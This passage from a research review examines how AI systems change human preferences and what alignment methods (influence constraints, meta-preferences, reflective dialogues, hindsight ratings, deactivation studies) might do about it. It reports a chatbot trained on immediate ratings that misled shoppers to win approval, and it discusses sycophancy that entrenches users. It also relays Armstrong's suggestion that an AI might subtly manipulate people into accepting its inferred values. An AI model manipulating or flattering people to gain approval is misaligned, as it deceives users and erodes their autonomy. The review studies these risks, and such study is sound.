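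Diana and Bob have identical tables of scores, and the two actions have the same effects in both cases. Yet many people would think Diana judges better when she is energetic than when she is tired. If they are right about both cases, no general rule that uses only the numbers can be right, because it must treat Bob and Diana alike. Designers could privilege a different θ for each person, but they would have to base that choice on something other than the numbers.

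Diana's case is not entirely clear either. She may have good reason to rest, and a trainer that overrides her whenever she is tired could be paternalistic. Carroll and colleagues mark the policy of always nudging her as hard to assess.

One objection is that the two descriptions are incomplete, and that Bob's numbers would differ from Diana's if they included everything that matters. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on missing information, but doubt that designers could obtain all of it in practice, particularly in the form of rewards. The missing facts include whether the conspiracy theories were false, whether Diana signed up for the trainer, and whether she could switch it off. These facts concern how the change came about, which Christman's conditions for autonomy and Colburn's test of covert influence also depend on. The formal process records that θ changed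 and how likely the change was, but not whether evidence, deceit or exercise caused it.

The converted Bob and the energetic Diana would both sincerely say they were glad of what the system did, even if they answered anonymously, had nothing to fear, and were asked in different words. If people are as likely to approve after manipulation as after growth, their approval cannot help a learner tell the two apart. It still shows what they want now, which a system may have good reason to respect, but it does not show that the system was right to change them.

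Combining a person's values from different times does not avoid the problem. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) summarises the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's argument that people whose values change should be guided by a weighted combination of their past, present and future values. If the natural Bob's scores have weight w and the converted Bob's have weight 1 − w, a conspiracy theory scores 100 − 200w and doing nothing scores 110w − 100. Doing nothing scores higher only if w is more than about 0.65. The same threshold applies to the tired Diana. To protect Bob and still let the trainer nudge Diana, we would have to give their earlier selves different weights, which we can't justify from the scores.

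Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people score the change itself, which might help. The framework can express such *meta-preferences* only indirectly, through people's scores for the actions that cause a change. With the extension, Diana could say that she hates being nudged but would like to become someone who exercises, while Bob could say that he would hate to become a conspiracy theorist. This would distinguish their cases before either of them changed. But afterwards Bob might be as glad to have changed as Diana, so designers would still have to decide whether the earlier or later self's view of the change counts. Always choosing the earlier self's view would block changes that people can appreciate only after going through them.

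### Constraints in place of a single judge

In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran argue that AI systems inevitably shape preferences and that the task is to govern how they do it. They criticise ParetoUD because it would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. They propose a system that tries to improve its estimate of a person's well-being over a whole course of events, but may choose only policies that meet certain constraints.

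Their model of the person is more detailed than a single θ with one reward function. It divides preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, longer commitments that form part of someone's identity, and abstract values. Beliefs are represented separately. The model also separates what the AI does from how designers have it present options and ask questions, so researchers can investigate whether the algorithm or the interface caused a change.

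Kanwal and Tran propose five constraints:

- *Inner coherence* limits how much the layers of a person's preferences conflict, added up over time.
- *Reflective endorsement* limits how dissatisfied the person is with the whole course of events when they look back from the end.
- *Bounded influence* limits how far the person's preferences move away from where they would have been under a baseline policy.
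- *Epistemic integrity* requires that the system is not expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape the person's preferences.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty* requires the system to favour keeping the person's options open when it is unsure what they want.

Kanwal and Tran call these constraints meta-preferences, although designers set them and the model includes no check that a particular person shares them. They present the model as a sketch, without experiments, and leave the measures and limits for later work.

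The endorsement constraint has this form:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is the whole course of events, θ_T is the person's preference state at the end, and ε is how much dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. D is high if the person, looking back, would have preferred some readily available alternative. D would be high in Derek's case, because the unhappy poet would wish his assistant had left him alone. The constraint would therefore rule out some of the harm that initial reward permits, as well as changes that people come to regret.

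The test helps much less when someone has grown used to a change. Suppose the care worker started on days, and the assistant then moved her to nights for three years. In the first months she missed having dinner with her children. Gradually she minded less, and by the end she would turn down a day rota if the assistant offered one. D is then close to zero, so the policy passes. A policy of keeping her on days might also have passed.

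Bob's conversion passes for the same reason. The final judgement is less dangerous as a constraint than as an objective, because the system gains nothing by producing a self who approves more strongly than ε requires. But the system also maximises an estimate of well-being. If that estimate relies on what people say, it will be higher for an enthusiastic, converted Bob, and the endorsement constraint will not stop the system from converting him.

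The result also depends on when the evaluation takes place. One month after her move to nights, the care worker would still have objected. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could require endorsement over a period instead of at a single moment. A period that included the care worker's first months on nights would capture her objections, but it would also capture the objections Diana had when she was tired, and those of anyone who hated the early stages of learning something they later valued.

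### Whether the other constraints would catch habituation

Inner coherence would make matters worse in one respect. The care worker's wish for family dinners conflicts with her work, so her score improves when the wish fades. Kanwal and Tran seem to intend the opposite remedy. In their example, someone works longer hours to support their family until the work starts to harm family life, and the solution is to change the goal about work. But their measure counts only how much the layers disagree, so losing a commitment scores as well as changing work hours to serve it.

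Epistemic integrity would help if she had wrongly come to believe that day staff earn less, but people can get used to nights while knowing all the relevant facts. Empowerment might help more, because it would give the assistant a reason to keep day shifts open to her. But this constraint matters most when the assistant is unsure of her preferences. An assistant that mistook her repeated replies for independent evidence would be almost certain that she endorsed nights, so it would have little reason to protect her other options.

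That leaves bounded influence, which does not depend on what she says at the end. At each time t, Kanwal and Tran compare her expected preferences under the assistant's policy with those she would have had under the baseline:

gap(t) = distance between expected θ_t with the policy and expected θ_t with the baseline

The gap must stay below a fixed limit at each step, and the sum of the gaps must stay within a second limit. If the baseline is a day rota, a gap opens as she grows used to nights over three years, and a low enough limit on the sum would rule the policy out even though she now approves of it. If the baseline is the night rota her employer already used, the gap is zero and the policy passes.

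Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline depends on the setting. For an AI tutor, it might be what a student would have come to want with a human tutor. They also acknowledge that no intervention is an inadequate baseline where people's existing preferences reflect structural harm, such as discrimination or addiction. In those cases, a limit on influence could protect preferences nobody should want to preserve, so someone still has to decide which changes are improvements.

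The formula also needs two fixes. Kanwal and Tran intend the limit at each step to control how fast preferences change, but it restricts only the size of the gap at any moment, so the assistant could use up the whole allowance in the first month and then stop. Comparing expected preferences can also miss influence altogether. If a policy were equally likely to make her love nights or hate them, the two changes could cancel out on average. Carroll and colleagues' definition would detect this influence because it compares the probabilities of all possible sequences.

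### Assistants that hold people to their past values

Lock-in could affect a whole society if most people used personal assistants that remembered what they used to value. Tomašev and colleagues model this with equations and simulations, usually of 1,000 people with one assistant each. Lists of numbers represent each person's values, the assistant's record of those values, and the values that would currently serve the person best in their social environment. People learn from their neighbours and from the environment, which keeps changing, but their assistants pull them back towards the recorded values, which always lag behind.

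For one person in a steadily changing environment, they derive this formula:

lag in steps = (α + λ) / (λ × w)

Here α is how strongly the assistant pulls the person towards its record, λ is how quickly it updates the record, and w is how quickly the person learns from the environment. With the paper's default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the person's values are 40 steps out of date, compared with 20 without the pull. If the assistant updated its record five times as quickly, the lag would fall to 24 steps.

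The distance between the person's values and the assistant's record depends on λ and the speed of change, but not on α. With the default settings, the record is always ten steps behind the person, however far the assistant has held them back. In the model, people base how much they use their assistant on how well it matches their values, so they have no reason to use it less. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*. Sycophancy makes it harder to escape, because people then underestimate how out of date the record is. Measuring only users' satisfaction with the match would not reveal the problem.

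In one simulation, the environment changed suddenly and greatly. People whose assistants pulled weakly (α = 0.1) recovered quickly. Those whose assistants pulled strongly (α = 0.5) were still far from the new best values when the run ended after 150 steps, and they kept using their assistants heavily. The equations imply that they would eventually catch up if the environment then stayed still.

In an extension of the model, institutions also adjust to what people value, so people who change slowly slow their institutions down too. If institutions adjust at the same rate as individuals learn, the environment changes at half the speed that outside pressures such as new technology would otherwise produce. Adding the default assistants reduces this fraction from a half to a third.

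These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Tomašev and colleagues assume that assistants pull people towards the past, so a stronger pull predictably leaves people further behind. An assistant that flatters people into wanting something new, as Bob's system does, would need a different equation. The persuasion experiments that Tomašev and colleagues cite show that AI models can change people's minds, but do not measure a pull towards a user's own earlier values.

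The model also counts people as doing well when their values suit their environment. By that standard, Christman's subservient wife did well before she moved, because her values fitted the culture that taught them to her. Tomašev and colleagues say they are not making an ethical claim and that resisting social change can be a moral necessity. But their proposed remedy, an adaptive assistant, relies on the same standard. The assistant would weaken its pull and update its record faster whenever the user's values were far from the best ones for the current environment. To do this, it would need to know those best values, and designers who supplied them would be choosing a privileged θ for everyone who used the assistant.

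## Methods that ask people to reflect on their preferences

Designers who do not want to choose one standard for everyone could ask each person which of their preferences should count. The answer would be a *meta-preference*, a preference about one's own preferences. In *Constructive Alignment*, designers set the meta-preferences, but other researchers try to get them from the person, much as Frankfurt explained endorsement in terms of second-order desires.

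Some researchers would ask people a single short question about their preferences, because they want first reactions. Others interview people for 15 minutes or more, because they assume that considered answers are closer to what people endorse.

### Preferences about preferences

Stuart Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal what a person wants. In 2019, Armstrong proposed that an AI should look at how people think. His proposal starts from *partial preferences*, which are comparisons people make in their minds between situations that differ in one respect. "I wish I were rich", for example, compares being rich with being poor and leaves everything else the same. Each partial preference is weighted by how strongly the person holds it. The proof does not apply to this method because two people can behave identically and still make different comparisons. Armstrong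 accepts that treating these comparisons as preferences is a normative assumption.

Nobody can yet read partial preferences directly from a brain, so Armstrong suggests relying on what people say in situations where they are likely to be truthful about their thinking. A system using this method would have to recognise those situations.

People also have only a few preferences in mind at any moment. Armstrong's *One-step hypothetical preferences* proposes finding the rest with *one-step hypotheticals*, short prompts, such as a friend's question or something on television, that lead a person to imagine a situation and judge it. Each prompt must be the first within a short period, perhaps a week, so that earlier prompts do not influence the judgement. A prompt can raise something the person has never considered, such as whether a tribe of Neanderthals discovered today should have human rights.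 Armstrong calls this the first tentative step of Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. The method elicits what people would think about a new problem as they are now, not what they would think if they were smarter.

No one could ask the same person thousands of "first" questions in the same week, so the AI would have to estimate most of the answers. Armstrong expects some answers to contradict each other, depending on wording and timing. The AI would group similar partial preferences, extend them to new cases and add them up according to their weights. Preferences about extreme situations would count for less. The AI would also correct for factual mistakes. If someone wants to date a person only because they wrongly expect it to bring them happiness and respect, the AI would keep the wishes for happiness and respect but discourage the date.

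Meta-preferences then raise or lower the weights of other preferences. An earlier post by Armstrong, *Learning (meta-)preferences*, uses a stricter, simple model in which a higher-order preference always overrides a lower one, and something counts as a bias only if the person regards it as one. The post mentions people who want to procrastinate less, but not if this would make them much less imaginative.

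Suppose, with invented numbers, that a writer has eight hours to divide between a report, the news and daydreaming, which she weights 3, 6 and 3. If the value of each activity grows with the logarithm of the time she spends on it, the best plan divides the hours in proportion to the weights. She also wishes she procrastinated less, which cuts the weights of the news and daydreaming to a third of their original values. But she gets ideas while daydreaming, so she also prefers that her efforts against procrastination not affect daydreaming.

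| What the system takes into account | Report | News | Daydreaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only her first-order preferences | 2 h | 4 h | 2 h |
| Also her wish to procrastinate less | 4 h | 2 h 40 min | 1 h 20 min |
| Also her wish to protect daydreaming | 3 h | 2 h | 3 h |
| All of these, with higher-order preferences as vetoes | 4 h | 0 h | 4 h |

Under the veto rule, the writer gets no time for the news, even if her wish to procrastinate less is weak. Armstrong's later version avoids this because it would let someone's strong love for a particular person outweigh a vague wish to meet some formal standard of behaviour. But neither version establishes whether daydreaming helps the writer or is just an excuse for putting off the report.

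### Objections to Armstrong's proposal

A reader on the forum where Armstrong published these ideas objected that many people have terrible meta-preferences. Marilyn Friedman's obedient wife may be an example. Her wish to be obedient would reduce the weight of her reluctance to wash the dishes, so the AI would overestimate how much she wants to wash them. Armstrong replied that in such cases the AI should give preferences more weight than meta-preferences. This would help her, but someone would have to decide which meta-preferences are bad, and they could not do so from the person's own preferences.

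The same reader would worry less if the AI learned from a careful philosopher, but thought the AI would then have to learn to do philosophy, which nobody knows how to teach it. Armstrong aims only for an adequate result, not an ideal one. Under his approach, a bigot's combined preferences would remain bigoted unless they rested on factual mistakes.

A system can also steer people through its choice of questions. If it asks the writer only whether she wishes she procrastinated less, the veto rule gives her eight hours of work on the report. If it also asks where her ideas come from, she gets four, though she could answer truthfully both times. *Learning (meta-)preferences* suggests using evidence that the AI cannot influence, such as the person's behaviour over the past year, to estimate what they wanted then. However, people's behaviour often doesn't show their meta-preferences. The AI might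 try to estimate which ones they would have endorsed that year if someone had asked, but the post acknowledges that the AI could then influence the result by choosing the questions.

Limiting the AI to short prompts reduces this influence but doesn't remove it. One reader asked whether a one-step hypothetical reveals a preference or forces a choice that the person later defends to stay consistent. Armstrong expected some of both. He did not think the later defence mattered, because nobody would ask the person all these questions. But it would matter for any question that a real system did ask.

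The AI also couldn't easily check its result by asking people to approve it. Armstrong expects that if an AI announced "this is what you really prefer", almost everyone would say no, because people dislike having values imposed on them. He suggests involving people in working out the result and, if the designers are confident that it is safe, perhaps letting the AI subtly manipulate people into accepting it. Another reader asked why the AI should not simply let people change the result, since they could trust the AI less if they discovered the manipulation. Approval obtained through manipulation would be no better evidence of endorsement than the converted Bob's approval of conspiracy theories.

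The proposal is theoretical, so there is no evidence about how well it would predict what people endorse. But researchers have tested systems that interview people about their judgements.

### Questioning people about particular judgements

The single reward model used in RLHF can leave out minority views, and in unfamiliar situations people may form a preference only when someone asks. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) addresses both problems with a system that builds a separate reward model for each person through conversation.

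The user starts with a value, such as respect, and looks at a few examples of an AI agent's behaviour. The system chooses these by grouping recorded behaviour and taking a typical case from each group. The user explains why each example is or isn't respectful. The system then uses a language model to guess which features the user relied on and to suggest others, and the user says whether these matter. Users who have changed their minds can judge the examples again.

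The system then looks for the example about which it is least certain:

uncertainty = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

If the model gives probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the uncertainty is 0.9, while probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give an uncertainty of 0.1. The user explains their view of the most uncertain example, and the system can repeat this step until it is confident enough. The finished reward model is a language model that reads the whole conversation before judging new behaviour.

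Blair and colleagues tested the system, which used GPT-3.5, with 30 people from the University of Waterloo. In one study, 21 people judged whether an agent picking apples and collecting garbage on a small grid respected the other agents. In the other, nine people decided whether a self-driving car should stay on course or swerve when either choice could harm someone. After the dialogue, each participant labelled 50 scenarios, and the researchers measured how well different reward models predicted the labels left out of training.

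| Reward model | Respect | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model with examples and explanations, but no reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Small neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The figures for respect adjust for unequal numbers of respectful and disrespectful scenarios, so guessing would score 50%. Reflective dialogue did best on respect because people had very different ideas of it. Participants used 12 features between them, such as whether the agent stayed in its own part of the grid, and only one pair used exactly the same set. People agreed more about the car dilemmas, and ordinary labels worked much better there.

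The dialogue needed only four examples per person in the first study and six in the second. In the car study, however, it took about 18 minutes on average, while labelling all 50 scenarios took about 12. Participants had some practice by the time they started labelling, which probably made them faster. Even so, a developer with 18 minutes of someone's time might have learned more about their views on the car dilemmas by collecting labels.

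Another difficulty is that participants labelled the scenarios after the dialogue. Blair and colleagues report that some participants revised their idea of respect because of the system's suggestions, and seven of the 21 judged the examples again. Suppose the system suggested that a respectful agent should collect garbage before picking apples, and a participant agreed. The participant's labels would then reflect this suggestion, and a reward model given the conversation would predict them better. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from changing people's views instead of learning the views they already had.

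Blair and colleagues see these revisions as evidence that reflection works, and they may be right. People who had never thought about how software agents could respect each other probably had few settled views to distort. The same process would be more worrying if the system asked about religion or marriage, where people often have firm views that a suggestion could change.

### Asking which value is wiser

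People who disagree about a slogan such as "Abortion is murder" may still care about some of the same things. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to find these shared concerns by asking people what they pay attention to when they choose. They define a value as a set of criteria that people use in choosing and do not treat merely as a means to something else. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs it to be open, which is only a practical requirement. They also want a place that allows an intimate conversation, and this criterion reflects something they value.

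Participants chose one of three difficult questions for a chatbot, such as what to tell a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. GPT-4 then interviewed them about how the chatbot should answer. If they began with a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 could ask what good the rule protected, when they had lived by it, or what someone they admired would pay attention to. Each interview aimed to produce a *values card*, a short list of things to look for in a good answer. A person who believed in following religious leaders might arrive at a card about helping the girl find people with more life experience. The researchers report that 97% of participants completed a card.

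GPT-4 then wrote stories in which a fictional person moved from one value to another, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. They called the resulting network a *moral graph*. They ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm that counts indirect support. If people judge B wiser than A and C wiser than B, the support for B also counts in favour of C.

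The trial involved 500 Americans who matched the population in age, sex and political affiliation, and the median participant took 15 minutes. It produced a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop of circular judgements. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants said they felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value's position in the graph was fair. Participants therefore judged the process favourably, but they did not judge an AI that followed the graph, because the researchers left training one for later.

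The ranking also gave prominence to knowledge that most participants lacked. A value called "informed autonomy", described most often by women who had considered an abortion, rose to the top of the PageRank results as more people took part, although it ranked slightly lower when the researchers counted only direct votes. Other participants may have recognised its importance without having had that experience.

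Participants may also have found the stories persuasive. The researchers told GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. A future trial could show some participants the change in one direction and others the reverse. If both groups said that the person had become wiser, their answers would reflect the storytelling more than the values.

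The moral graph has since become part of a broader research programme. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should align AI systems together with the companies, markets and governments that use them. They consider preferences a poor basis for this because preferences mix values with addiction, social pressure and passing fads.

Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value*, which record why something matters to a person and how it relates to their other values. For example, an assistant might find that a user who wants to live healthily cares more about enjoying physical activity than about improving medical test results. Designers could also require any new value to correct an error or omission in the one it replaces.

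These rules could keep many slogans and impulses out of a system's record of what people value, but they would be less effective against a mistaken value that someone could justify well. *Full-Stack Alignment* presents the 2024 trial as a case study and describes its general approach as still mostly theoretical. It leaves open whether values collected this way can reliably guide an AI "in ways users would endorse".

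### Whether the methods would help the care worker

If the care worker has grown used to nights, a method has to raise alternatives she no longer considers. Researchers could use a one-step hypothetical to ask her to imagine a week of undisturbed sleep, since Armstrong wants these prompts to raise new issues. But he also wants them to be short, and she may not remember what such a week was like. Her answer would then show how she imagines day work, which may differ from how she would find it if she tried it.

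In a reflective dialogue, an assistant could show a worker several rotas and ask what she likes about each. If she rejects an early day shift, the assistant could ask whether being home for dinner with her children would change her mind. This is useful only if the examples include day shifts. If her employer included only variations on the night rota, it would learn in detail which nights she prefers, but not whether she would rather work days.

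Her values card could leave out undisturbed sleep. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that people cannot easily invent a card for a value they have never lived by, because they would not know what to pay attention to. This difficulty gives some protection against slogans, but people can also stop noticing what they are used to. After years of working nights, she might describe her clients' needs in detail and not mention her own tiredness. A story about a colleague who realised how much sleep mattered could remind her of it, or persuade her to overstate its importance to her.

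Reflection does even less to protect her from her employer. She may reasonably be more careful in an interview about her reasons than with a yes-or-no question, because she would reveal more about herself. In Blair and colleagues' system, the reward model uses the whole conversation, so her employer could not run it without keeping a record of what she said. The moral graph's designers also want auditors to be able to trace each winning value to the people who described it, which would make the process easier to check but might discourage her from speaking freely.

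An outside organisation could run the interviews and give the employer only a summary, but she would still have to trust that organisation, which might be only partly independent. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* reports that OpenAI funded the moral graph trial, although the participants did not depend on the company for their shifts. Klingefjord and colleagues also concede that their method cannot resolve conflicts in which one side must lose. If her employer needs someone to work nights and nobody wants to, the staff might agree on which values are wise and still disagree about who should do it.

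### How reflection can reproduce or change a preference

People reflect on their preferences using the values and beliefs they already have. Reflection helps when some of their preferences conflict, as when the writer reads the news for hours and wishes she didn't. It helps less when the same upbringing has shaped both the preference and the standards they judge it by, as with Christman's subservient wife. An hour-long interview with her would give a fuller account of her beliefs but little new evidence about whether she would hold them if she had grown up differently.

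An interviewer can suggest ideas that the person has not considered, but the suggestions may themselves change what the person wants. Armstrong keeps the questions short to limit such changes, while Blair and colleagues welcome them as a sign that people are working out what they think. A designer therefore has to choose between leaving people with a narrow view of their options and having more influence over their answers.

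Edelman and colleagues recognise a version of this problem in systems that learn from long conversations. It becomes hard to tell what users would have said themselves from AI suggestions they simply accepted. Users may be satisfied either way. The researchers list as an open question how to tell whether an AI is helping someone think about their values or subtly manipulating them.

Experiments could at least measure how much the questioning affects people's answers. Blair and colleagues could have asked half their participants to label the scenarios before the dialogue as well as after it, and asked everyone to label some again a month later to see whether any changes lasted. They could also have randomly varied which features the system suggested. If people's idea of respect depended heavily on the suggestions they received, a reward model trained on their answers would partly learn what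 the system had suggested. This would be less of a worry if participants reached similar conclusions whatever the suggestions, though they might agree only because they shared a blind spot.

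## Methods that collect judgements later or under changed conditions

The care worker answers interview questions about her values while she is still working nights, among colleagues who also work nights. A researcher could instead ask her the same question once she has seen what the rota leads to, after she has spent some months away from it, or on the understanding that everyone's hours would change along with hers. If her answer changes, her first answer depended partly on her situation, though someone still has to decide which answer to trust.

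### Ratings that wait for the consequences

People who rate advice as soon as they receive it have to guess how it will turn out, and the adviser can influence their guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on immediate ratings therefore rewards a chatbot for raising false hopes. They propose *hindsight simulation*, in which raters see a forecast of the consequences before they rate.

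Their main test takes place in an imaginary shop. A customer has one requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses among three products whose features only the chatbot can see. Training then has four steps:

1. The customer questions the chatbot and either buys a product or leaves.
2. A second model, the *world model*, simulates what happens next, such as whether the new television turns out to have 8K resolution.
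3. A rater who knows this outcome compares the whole episode with another one and picks the better of the two.
4. The researchers train the chatbot on these comparisons.

Ordinary RLHF skips the second step. In both versions, language models played the customer and the rater, so training used no human ratings. The world model can make its forecast without seeing the chatbot's claims, so that the chatbot cannot make the forecast more favourable by exaggerating.

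Liang and colleagues score each decision by how well it serves the customer. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. A suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so paying $1,250 when another suitable television cost $1,000 scores 0.8. In the simulations, one chatbot trained on immediate ratings earned an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' decisions scored −0.71. When it was trained on hindsight ratings instead, its average rating was 0.41 and the decisions scored 0.18.

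The researchers then had 200 people shop with two further chatbots, one trained each way.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choices to return the product | 64% | 23% |

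A developer who looked only at the first row would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. However, the immediate ratings correlated with how good the decisions were for the chatbot trained with hindsight, while the other chatbot showed no significant correlation. Immediate approval may therefore be decent evidence of a good decision when the system has not learned to elicit that approval.

The shop is an easy case, because the researchers assigned participants their requirement and nobody's wishes changed. The customers were mistaken about a fact, as Railton's Lonnie was about the milk. People who bought nothing got no new information before their second rating, so they would not have found out if a chatbot had wrongly put them off a suitable television.

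A forecast can also stop too early. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the consequences beyond its end can distort a comparison between two AI policies:

largest error = γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here N is the number of steps the rater sees, r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards in one step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of each step relative to the one before. The unseen steps account for a share γ^(N+1) of what could be at stake. If each step is a month and γ is 0.9, a three-month forecast could leave out up to 66% of what matters to the care worker, and a one-year forecast up to 25%. The rater can therefore easily miss harm that builds up slowly, such as the effects of poor sleep.

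Even a long and accurate forecast may not convey how five hours of sleep a day feels in the third winter of nights.

It also matters when she gives the rating, because her values may change. If she judges a forecast today, she applies her present values with better information, which is close to what the idealisation accounts require. Training on a rating she gives after three years of nights would be close to the final-reward objective, which ignores her earlier objections. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that her preferences stay the same.

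### What people would ideally want

Researchers don't need to wait for a later judgement if people already know that they want one thing and wish they wanted another. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built two news article recommenders around this difference. They asked 898 people how much they would "actually" want to read each of 52 articles, and how much they would "ideally" want to. Both answers are stated preferences, but the second resembles Frankfurt's second-order desires because it concerns what people would like to want.

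The researchers used these answers to train models to predict both kinds of preference for ten of the articles. New users didn't have to answer the question about ideals, because the models estimated both preferences from how likely users said they were to read each of the other 42 articles now or save it for later. The model of actual preferences was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal, and the model of ideal preferences was more likely to recommend tips on personal finance.

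In the main experiment, 6,488 people were recommended an article that matched their predicted actual preferences, one that matched their predicted ideal preferences, or a random one. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual-preference and ideal-preference articles would have differed. Participants could choose between the recommended article and a random one from the set of ten. Whatever they chose, everyone then read the recommended article, so that the later answers did not come only from people who had wanted to read it.

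| Measure (scales run from 1 to 7) | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Expected the recommendation to make them better off | 3.37 | 4.06 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People clicked on and enjoyed one recommender's suggestions more, but judged the other's to be more worthwhile. A system trained on clicks would have learned to recommend the scandal to people who thought they would be better off with the finance tips.

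The experiment is a weaker test of hindsight than it appears. Before reading, people given ideal-preference articles rated how much better off they expected to be 0.69 points higher than the other group did. Afterwards, they rated how much better off they felt 0.71 points higher, so reading hardly changed the difference. People may have predicted their reactions well, or they may have based both answers on the type of article, since financial advice sounds more beneficial than gossip. Asking them a month later whether they had used any of the tips would help distinguish these explanations.

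More recent work collects considered judgements repeatedly. *Compass* (2026) builds reflection into everyday use of a social media feed instead of asking people to configure the feed once. It reports that interactions during scrolling can meaningfully narrow the gap between what engagement-based ranking shows people and what they want after reflection. Repeated questions can track changes in a person's ideals and avoid relying on an answer given in a single mood. But someone who answers while scrolling is still influenced by the feed, much as Watson's angry squash player is still angry. It would be worth comparing these answers with ones the same person gives the next morning.

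If the scheduling assistant asked the care worker which hours she would ideally work, it might learn that she still wants days but is resigned to nights. But if that wish has faded, she may sincerely say that nights are ideal. Predicting her ideal hours from her colleagues' answers, as the article recommender did with strangers' answers, would not help if the colleagues have all adapted to the same rota.

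### A period without it

Researchers can test whether long exposure has shaped someone's preference by removing the exposure and asking again. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, did this with Facebook in the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. In their randomised experiment, people who deactivated their accounts reported higher subjective well-being. They spent less time online and more time socialising with family and friends, though also more time watching television alone.

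Participants also stated how much they would have to be paid to give up Facebook. According to Bursztyn and colleagues, the median was $100, in a sample that probably included many heavy users. After the deactivation, people used Facebook much less and valued it less than they otherwise would have. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual measures, which rely on such amounts, may overstate how much people benefit.

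The lower price has at least two explanations. People may have learned that they could manage without Facebook, in which case the later price is better informed. Or they may have got used to being without it, in which case neither price should count for more. By Elster's reversal test, the lasting drop in use fits learning somewhat better, but people who came back for less time each day did not fully return to their old situation.

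People can also overlook something when they judge later. Those who left Facebook knew less about the news after the four weeks, and they may not have noticed this when they named their price. Researchers should also ask at several points during the break, since someone might value a service more after a few days because they miss it, and less after a few months because they no longer do.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) applies the method to AI assistants. The study recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to stop using AI for $40 a week. Some stopped for one day and the others for two weeks. Everyone had agreed to the same terms, so the difference between the groups does not reflect who was willing to take a break. The longer break reduced loneliness and increased social contact, which is surprising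 because 84.4% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity rather than company.

The study excluded anyone who would have demanded more than $40 a week, so it may have missed the most attached users. Lower loneliness is a benefit of the break, but it doesn't show that participants would endorse using AI less, since some might accept a little loneliness to finish their work sooner. Asking for their price before and after the break, as in the Facebook experiment, would better indicate how they weigh the two.

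For the care worker, removal means working days for a few months. Suppose that before the trial she would want an extra $80 a week to give up nights, and after it only $20 (the figures are invented). In that case, much of her attachment to nights came from working them. It would help to compare her with a day worker who spent the same months on nights, because the assistant would otherwise count every change away from nights as an improvement. If both workers came to prefer their new hours, the trial would give no reason to choose one rota over the other.

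### When everyone else stays

People who deactivated their Facebook accounts still lived among people who used Facebook. A person might find that unbearable and still wish that nobody used the service. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested for this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025) by asking American college students about TikTok and Instagram. Their main sample included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

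Bursztyn and colleagues first asked each student to choose between keeping their account and giving it up for four weeks for various sums. They then asked students to choose again, assuming that all other participating students at their university had received a similar request. Finally, students chose between closing everyone's accounts, including their own, and leaving everyone's open. Those who chose to close them were then offered money to leave them open instead. A student who turned down $20 was in effect willing to pay at least $20 to have everyone's accounts closed.

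| Situation, for four weeks | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Needed $55 | Needed $47 |
| Leaving when the others have also been asked to | Needed $39 | Needed $37 |
| Everyone leaving, themselves included | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The change from needing money to paying it looks inconsistent, but the two questions compare using the platform with different things:

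value of staying = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

value of the platform existing = u(1, X) − u(0, 0)

In these formulas, u(1, X) is how well off a student is as a user when a share X of other people use the platform, and u(0, X) is how well off the same student is as a non-user. If life without the platform, u(0, 0), is set at zero, being a user is worth −$24 to the average TikTok user. Staying is worth $55 more than leaving while others stay, so leaving is worth −$79. Students stay because leaving on their own would be worse, although they would be better off if the platform did not exist.

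The reasons users gave fit this explanation. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among users who wished the platform did not exist, 40% of those on TikTok and 76% of those on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. When the researchers ran the same experiment on map apps, which do little harm to people who don't use them, students valued the apps' existence. Only 5% said they would prefer a world without them, so a general dislike of technology does not explain the result.

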